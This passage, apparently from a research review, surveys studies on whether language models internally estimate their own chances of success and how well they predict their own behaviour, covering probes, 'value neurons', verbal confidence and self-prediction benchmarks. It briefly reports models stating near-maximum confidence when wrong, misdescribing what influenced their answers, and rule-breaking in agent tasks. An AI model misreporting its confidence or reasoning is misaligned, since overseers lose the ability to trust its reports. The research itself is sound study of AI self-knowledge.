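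Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer in a model's reasoning was right. Reasoning models often reach an answer, write something like "wait", and try again, so Zhang and colleagues split the text at these points. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, AUROC was 0.84 on competition mathematics. A probe trained on those problems did about as well on grade-school math (0.83) but much worse on logic puzzles (0.63). Their most striking result, an AUROC above 0.9 on the AIME contest for a larger model, is based on 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems.

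Xu and colleagues came closer to measuring V itself. At the end of each paragraph of a solution, they had the model finish the problem several times from that point and took its success rate as the value. They then trained a probe on the model's activations to predict how much each paragraph had raised or lowered that rate, using only paragraphs that changed it by more than 30 percentage points. To test the probe, they had the model write four versions of each next paragraph and used the probe to pick one. Accuracy averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random and 67.3% when it was based on the model's own estimate of how likely each version was to be correct. The probe therefore picked good steps better than the model's explicit judgment did.

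### Does the model use the estimate?

To test whether the model uses what a probe can read, Xu and colleagues identified the activations that mattered most to their value probe, which they called "value neurons". In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning, they set the top 1% of them to zero in a single layer. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left it between 73.4% and 77.0%.

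These neurons probably carry much more than an estimate of the model's chances of success, since losing only that estimate should not cause a fall to 1.2%. That loss should change when the model checks its work or gives up, but the model should still be able to add. Removing the neurons from one layer cut accuracy on GSM8K from 93.0% to 52.8% but barely changed accuracy on two sets of factual questions. Xu and colleagues read this as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward, but a disturbance also has more chances to cause a mistake in a long solution than in a one-line answer. They call the evidence preliminary and note that the neurons they selected may overlap with those that have large activations.

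Zhang and colleagues tested how well the 8-billion-parameter model uses the estimate by stopping it as soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer at least a 0.85 probability of being right. The model wrote about 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. When it wasn't stopped, the model kept checking answers even though its own activations indicated they were probably right. They conclude that it doesn't use this information efficiently. Ordinary pass-or-fail grading puts little pressure on it to do so, since an unnecessary check isn't penalized.

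Agents show a similar gap when they choose between actions. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) found that a linear probe could read from agents' activations which action had the higher value, yet the agents still often chose the worse one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a closer link for abstention, where the model's confidence affected whether it abstained. But activations just before the answer only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59), and any further information about correctness in those activations did not help predict abstention (0.51). The model's abstentions therefore depended on confidence that was a poor guide to whether it was right.

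### What reinforcement learning changes

Few studies compare these signals before and after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found a much weaker signal in the ordinary chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than in the version of Llama trained on R1's reasoning, but that version learned by imitating R1's text, not from rewards. Of their six reasoning models, only QwQ-32B had itself gone through reinforcement learning. Its probes had calibration errors between 0.03 and 0.13, about the same as for the five models that learned by imitation (0.01 to 0.14).

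Two other results suggest that some of the machinery exists before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues found value neurons in overlapping positions in two models trained from Qwen-2.5-7B by different reinforcement learning runs, as one would expect if both had inherited them. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, used DeepSeek R1's recipe to train a model on CountDown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Switching off as few as three attention heads, which carry information between tokens, stopped the model from verifying its answers. They found similar components in the model they had started from. But checking an answer in this game only means comparing two numbers in the text, which requires no estimate of the model's own reliability.

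*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) tracked probes during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. As training went on, the activations became more informative about human difficulty ratings and less informative about ratings derived from language models. The paper concludes that training overwrites the model-derived signal because it is noisy. Neither rating measures this model's own success rate, so the result doesn't show whether the model's estimate of its own chances of success improved.

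A more direct test, based on the definition of value, would be to train a probe before reinforcement learning and measure the model's success rate on each question again afterwards. If the probe tracks value, its scores should rise most on the questions the model has learned to solve. If its scores stay the same, the probe was detecting some property of the questions themselves.

### Stated confidence compared with the probe

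Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the probe's AUROC was 0.11 to 0.22 higher than that of stated confidence on every subject except GSM8K. Xu and colleagues report a similar gap for predictions made before the model answers. Their value neurons averaged 0.67 and stated confidence averaged 0.52, though question length alone scored 0.62. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Probes on the same questions reach 0.6 to 0.8.

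The gap also appears in calibration. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the probabilities an 8-billion-parameter model stated for future events had a calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe on its activations. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that activations showed when a chain of reasoning was running on corrupted input, while the stated confidence depended on whether the final answer looked plausible.

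These comparisons give the probe an advantage, because it learns from many graded answers while the model gets no such practice at stating its confidence. Even so, on simple arithmetic, the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B had a higher AUROC than the probe (0.91 versus 0.84).

### Why the report and the probe differ

One possible reason models report their chances of success inaccurately is that ordinary outcome rewards don't score stated confidence, so a model that always says 95% loses no reward. Training with rewards that score stated confidence did make it more accurate, but this doesn't show whether the model learned to report information it already had or found new information.

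The information may also fail to reach the part of the network that produces the words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained one probe to predict a model's accuracy and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both worked, but their directions in the activations were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. This suggests that stated confidence isn't a simple readout of the accuracy signal, though later layers could still combine the two.

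Models do report some internal information about their answers, but it reflects their own verdict rather than whether the answer is correct. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) had models answer questions and then judge whether the answers were right. A probe on activations recorded before the request for a judgment predicted the later verdict closely (r = 0.91). Among 1,764 wrong answers, the probe's predictions still correlated with the verdict (r = 0.83) and the stated confidence (r = 0.60). So the model had already formed its verdict, right or wrong, before it was asked to judge. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence mostly follows whether the model goes ahead with an answer. A calibrated version of the probability the model gave to its answer predicted correctness better, with an AUROC between 0.62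 and 0.80 in models that don't reason first.

A third explanation is that the model may report its chances of success poorly because it has no estimate of them. A probe could still get a high AUROC by detecting that a question is hard for most models, without detecting anything specific to this one.

### Does the probe read the question or the model?

Researchers can test this by trying to predict one model's success from another model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, did so with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For example, they trained a probe on Llama's activations to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly. Probes on another model's activations predicted a model's success about as well as probes on its own. Two models were either both right or both wrong on about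 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so anything that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's most of the time.

They then tested the same probes only on questions where exactly one of the two models was right. A difficulty score can't separate these cases, because it is the same for both models. On factual questions, probes on the model's own activations now did consistently better than the rest, closing about 5% of the gap between the best competing probe and a perfect score. On mathematics they had no advantage. The factual advantage appeared only from about the tenth to fifteenth layer onward, which fits the idea that it reflects whether the model has found a fact in its memory.

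The factual advantage is real but very small. In a later comparison that also included the larger Qwen-3-32B, the reported gains imply that the three smaller models' own probes had an AUROC of only about 0.53 to 0.59 on the disputed factual questions, even at their best layer. Most of what these probes detect is therefore shared between models. The lack of an advantage in mathematics matters more here, because reinforcement learning with automatic checks relies heavily on mathematics. However, all of these models are fairly small, and the probes used only the question, not the model's reasoning.

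*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with larger models. After Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B were both fine-tuned to judge answers, Qwen predicted more accurately than Llama whether Llama's answers were right, so a stronger judge was more useful than one judging its own work.

Comparing two answers to the same question also removes the effect of difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that early in the reasoning, activations added little to a prediction that already included the question's difficulty, but still distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question. Difficulty can't explain that difference, but a mistake visible in the text might. Damani and colleagues found that a second copy of a model could judge the first one's mathematics solutions well just by reading them.

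The best evidence that models can have information specific to themselves is still the delegation experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which the Qwen models' choices followed their own success more closely than they followed another model's. The experiment trained the models on labels from their own attempts, so it shows that such information can become available but does not show that outcome rewards alone would produce it.

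### Does an estimate count if the model can't report it?

There is a good case that AlphaZero's prediction meets the working definition of a self-model. It comes from AlphaZero's own games, changes as AlphaZero improves, and guides its moves. We don't usually require people to put this kind of knowledge into words. A tennis player who keeps running around her backhand seems to know it is weak, even if she would deny it when asked.

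The argument against calling AlphaZero's prediction a self-model is that it describes the position rather than the player. The tennis player could use what she knows about her backhand to decide what to practice or which partner to choose, whereas AlphaZero can use its prediction only to compare positions. On this view, a self-model has to separate facts about the agent from facts about its surroundings, which AlphaZero's prediction doesn't do.

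Zeng and colleagues use a different definition, based only on whether a model's answers about itself match its behavior. By that definition, AlphaZero has no self-model, but a chatbot that repeats an accurate generalization about chatbots can have one. Ashuach and colleagues build on research into privileged access, meaning whether a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. A probe can find such information even if the model never uses it or talks about it.

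The policy gradient can reward a model's estimate of its own success only through the tokens that the estimate changes. If the estimate helps the model decide when to abstain or call a tool, an outcome reward can strengthen it without the model learning to describe it. Training strengthens an accurate description only if the task scores it or if it shares a mechanism with the estimate. G. and Lindsey found that even a model's implicit and explicit recognition of its own text use different mechanisms. If outcome rewards create self-models, those self-models may therefore resemble AlphaZero's more than a person's description of herself, and testers who only ask models about themselves would miss them.

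## What happens when self-prediction is trained directly

Outcome rewards affect a model's description of itself only indirectly, but researchers can also train it directly by measuring what the model does, asking it to predict that behavior, and training it toward the right answer. If a model becomes good at predicting itself only when trained on labels from its own behavior, ordinary outcome rewards probably leave much of the ability undeveloped. A pass-or-fail score on mathematics problems is also unlikely to improve self-prediction more than direct training does, so if direct training achieves little, outcome rewards probably will too.

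### Training a model on its own habits

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might be asked what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete a sentence beginning "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They also asked whether the model would continue a number sequence with an even number, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked about a property of the response because a model could reproduce the response itself by ignoring the question and just answering the prompt. The models had to reply at once, without written reasoning.

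The labels came from running each model on the prompts and recording what it wrote. The models were then fine-tuned with ordinary SFT on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested on six other datasets with the same kinds of question. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Before this training, the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer to that kind of question. They were finished chat models, so whatever reinforcement learning they had gone through had not taught them to predict themselves. But they date from 2024 or earlier, before developers made heavy use of verifiable rewards.

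Binder and colleagues then tested for privileged access. They trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behavior, and compared the two models' predictions of how the first would behave.

| Model whose behavior is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
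| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior much less accurately than Llama predicted its own, even though GPT-4o is the more capable model. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting its own behavior.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. In a single pass through the network, the model works out what it would write and then finds the second character of that answer. GPT-4o can't do this for Llama, because its own calculation produces GPT-4o's answer. On this account, training teaches the model to apply a calculation it already performs to a new task, rather than giving it facts about itself.

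Binder and colleagues changed the trained GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. This fits the simulation account, because a simulation changes along with the weights, while memorized facts would have gone out of date.

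Simulation is also limited, because a network can't write a long text within one pass. The trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the length of their response. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer after being asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. The closed-loop argument is mainly about long attempts, so the ability that Binder and colleagues found is least useful where the pressure for self-modeling should be greatest.

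### Habits learned by imitation

In Binder and colleagues' experiment, the labels described the model's own behavior. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples that showed a habit without describing it, such as choosing the riskier of two economic options or writing insecure code. The training included no questions about the model, but when asked about themselves afterward, the fine-tuned models often described the habit. For example, the model trained on insecure code described its code as insecure.

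The researchers chose these answers, so the model learned to describe itself from text it had not generated. The persona account of Marks and colleagues predicts this result, because training on a few thousand risky choices makes a reckless character more probable, and such a character describes itself as reckless.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a habit that no character would have. They fine-tuned it on 500 general questions to use randomly chosen words from a list of 50 as the first or second word of its answer. After fine-tuning, the model was more accurate on questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which had not appeared in training. General knowledge about AI systems can't explain the improvement, because the words were random.

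But the result has a simpler explanation than self-knowledge. Naphade and colleagues asked for the word itself and allowed the model to output only the 50 labels. A model that has learned to answer a question with "lantern" will tend to write "lantern" whenever it sees that question, even if it ignores the text that follows. Binder and colleagues avoided this shortcut by asking about properties of the answer. Naphade and colleagues themselves conclude that the model reuses its answers to prompts as answers to questions about those prompts.

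Betley and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, since a model that has only learned to write insecure code has not learned a description of that habit to repeat. Together, the two experiments weaken the claim that a model must train on its own samples to describe itself. But they cover only habits that the training data showed openly and consistently. Training data would not show a model's error rate on five-digit products in this way unless someone had first measured it.

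### Do models know themselves better than others know them?

Later work has both supported and challenged Binder and colleagues' test. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites a paper that found that models predict other models better the more similar they are. A model's advantage in predicting itself came from being most similar to itself, with no added benefit from being the same model. Binder and colleagues' main comparison used two models from different developers, so it can't show whether the advantage came from similarity or from being the same model.

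Naphade and colleagues report that, even without fine-tuning, models on average predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). Their benchmark has 796 items in four tasks, including predicting one of the first ten words of an answer and identifying which of five similar questions led to a given response. An advantage is easier to get here than in *Looking Inward*, because the other models had no training on the target's behavior. A model that simply answers as it usually would is already closer to its own behavior than to another model's.

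In another of their tests, GPT-5.2 had to predict immediately which action it would choose in an ethical dilemma if it reasoned at length. Its prediction was closer to its eventual choices than the choice it made when it had to decide at once. Naphade and colleagues take this as proof that the model has access to its long-term behavior. But in a Qwen model given the same two prompts, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more evenly over the text, which they think leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, GPT-5.2 may simply have made a better decision when told to imagine thinking it over.

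Blandfort found that models had almost no advantage in predicting their own conduct, such as giving in to pushback. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did (r = +0.35 against +0.24). A separate model also predicted a model's behavior better than the model itself did when both used the same record of its past behavior (+0.28 against +0.19). Fine-tuning models on their own records improved their predictions of a given behavior but also changed that behavior, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before fine-tuning. The improvement did not spread broadly to other behaviors.

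Blandfort also estimated how much there is for a model to know about itself specifically, measured as the share of reliable variation in its behavior that other models' behavior doesn't explain. This share reached about 0.97 for rule-breaking in agent tasks, but was only about 0.04 for accuracy across school and university subjects, because models largely do poorly on the same subjects. The accuracy result fits the finding by Ashuach and colleagues that most of what predicts one model's success also predicts another's.

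### A benchmark of self-prediction

The broadest test so far is the August 2026 benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, who also used reinforcement learning to train models on the same kinds of questions. Its nine tasks include asking a model whether an edit to a prompt would change its answer, how likely it is to answer correctly, which part of a prompt affects its answer most, and how often its code would contain a certain feature. In two tasks the model writes free text, either predicting its full response or proposing an edit that would change its answer. The prompts cover mathematics, coding, harmful requests and social bias.

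To find the true answer, Zeng and colleagues run the model. If the question is whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's answer, they collect its answers to the original and edited prompts and check whether the most common answer differs. They ask the model to predict this in a separate conversation. A model whose answers change in 5% of cases could score 95% by always saying "no", so they subtract the score of a baseline that always predicts the model's most common result, or its average if the answer is a number. They call the difference the model's "skill". A skill of 0 means that the model's predictions are no better than the baseline's.

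Among 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, at 0.147 on a scale that goes up to 1. More capable models did not consistently do better.

In many of the mistakes, the model described what a sensible assistant would do, as the selection view would predict. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was given a word problem that contained an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. It named this instruction as the main influence on its answer, but it had ignored the instruction in all five samples. The part that affected its answer was a request to convert minutes into hours. In another case, it estimated a 92% chance that its code would call one of Python's built-in functions, because the standard solution does, but only one sample in five did. In the word problem where GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mispredicted the effect of a false statement, both predicted that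 they would trust the arithmetic over the statement.

### Rewarding correct predictions

Zeng and colleagues built their training data from about 100 public datasets, leaving out those used in the benchmark. For each prompt, another language model proposed edits meant to either change or preserve the answer. The model in training then answered the original and edited prompts, and the result became the label. If an edit did not have the intended effect, the other model revised it and tried again. This produced between 1,088 and 1,275 examples per task for Llama 3.1 8B.

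In training, the model sampled 16 answers to each question about itself. An answer in the required format earned 0.5, plus up to 1 more for accuracy. Nearly all labels came from the model as it was before training. Zeng and colleagues tried updating the labels during reinforcement learning on one task, but this made the results worse.

The table shows average skill on all the tasks before and after training. The last two columns leave out the two free-text tasks, for which the benchmark sets the dummy predictor's score to zero. A model can earn high skill on those tasks with little self-knowledge, since two answers to the same mathematics problem often look alike whoever wrote them.

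| Model | All nine tasks, before | After | Seven tasks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | −0.104 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | −0.013 | −0.002 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | −0.027 | −0.001 |

All three models improved on average, but on the seven tasks with a real baseline, the trained models only matched a predictor that always gives the same answer. Results varied somewhat between tasks. When the models had to pick which of three edits would most likely change their answer, their skill after training was between 0.07 and 0.11.

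Part of the improvement also came from following the format, because the benchmark gives the worst score to any answer a program can't parse. Zeng and colleagues attribute to better predictions 38% of GPT-OSS's gain in raw score, 45% of Llama's, and 88% of Qwen's, which was the smallest gain.

Training Llama on a single task often raised its scores on others, though unevenly. Zeng and colleagues also trained models only on long conversations, where each model had to predict how a judge would rate its behavior if an earlier turn were edited. This raised the benchmark scores of Llama and GPT-OSS but lowered Qwen's.

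To test for privileged access, Zeng and colleagues trained models on one task, predicting how likely an edit is to change an answer, and had them predict each other. Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did. Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did (0.129 against 0.067 for Qwen's behavior, and 0.125 against 0.085 for GPT-OSS's). Llama started with much lower skill than Qwen, so the difference in general ability may have hidden an advantage Llama had in predicting itself. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the gains from training don't consistently come from privileged access. That leaves open whether the models learned about themselves or about how prompts affect language models in general.

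### Does the method of training matter?

Zeng and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with SFT on that same task.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, average skill | Qwen3-8B, average skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.007 | 0.108 |
| SFT | −0.069 | −0.019 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | −0.110 | 0.104 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.070 | 0.129 |

On the whole benchmark, SFT made both models worse, while reinforcement learning alone made both better. On the trained task, predicting whether an edit would change the answer, SFT was slightly ahead for Llama, with an AUROC of about 0.73 compared with 0.70 for reinforcement learning. But Zeng and colleagues found that after SFT the models often wrote gibberish on tasks they had not trained on. Yang and colleagues saw similar damage when they trained models to delegate using labels alone.

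For SFT, Zeng and colleagues compared six formats for the example answers. The best format for both models quoted the model's actual responses to the original and edited prompts before giving the probability. Those examples teach the model to write out what it would do and then base its answer on that. Binder and colleagues suspect that models do this simulation internally.

These examples are off-policy in the sense that the model did not sample the training text as an answer to the question. But the text describes what the model itself did, so its content is on-policy even though the method is SFT. The same is true of Binder and colleagues' labels. KnowRL is nearly the reverse, because its model samples its own judgments but gets no outside information about whether it can do the tasks.

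A model can learn to predict itself without training on its own samples or using a policy gradient. But to learn anything about its own behavior that the researchers did not put there themselves, it needs either training data that records that behavior or a signal already in its weights. On-policy reinforcement learning always provides a record of the model's behavior, but usually only as a score.

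### The missing comparison

These experiments all trained models on self-prediction or on a chosen habit. None compared a model's scores on a self-prediction benchmark before and after ordinary RLVR, with no questions about the model itself in training. That comparison would show directly whether outcome rewards improve how accurately a model answers questions about itself.

The closest evidence compares pretrained models with their finished versions. Average skill rose from −0.037 to 0.108 for Qwen3-8B and from −0.259 to −0.007 for Llama. Zeng and colleagues don't interpret this as a gain in self-modeling, because pretrained models often fail to answer in the required format, and the finished versions went through several kinds of training.

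One finished model still provides a hint. GPT-OSS-20B had gone through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks before Zeng and colleagues tested it. On the task most relevant to Schulman's argument, predicting its own chance of answering correctly, its skill was 0.012, hardly better than always guessing its average accuracy. Either the training did not teach the model which questions it would get right, or the model learned this in a form it couldn't report.

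Researchers could use the released versions of Olmo 3 to make the missing comparison. They would have to measure each version's behavior separately, since RLVR changes it, and allow for outputs becoming less varied. If edits change a model's answers 50% of the time before RLVR and 5% of the time after it, the dummy predictor's accuracy rises from 50% to 95%, and the highest possible skill falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The model could then appear to know itself less well just because its answers had become more consistent. Binder and colleagues handled a similar problem by choosing test prompts on which the model's behavior was about equally varied before and after training.
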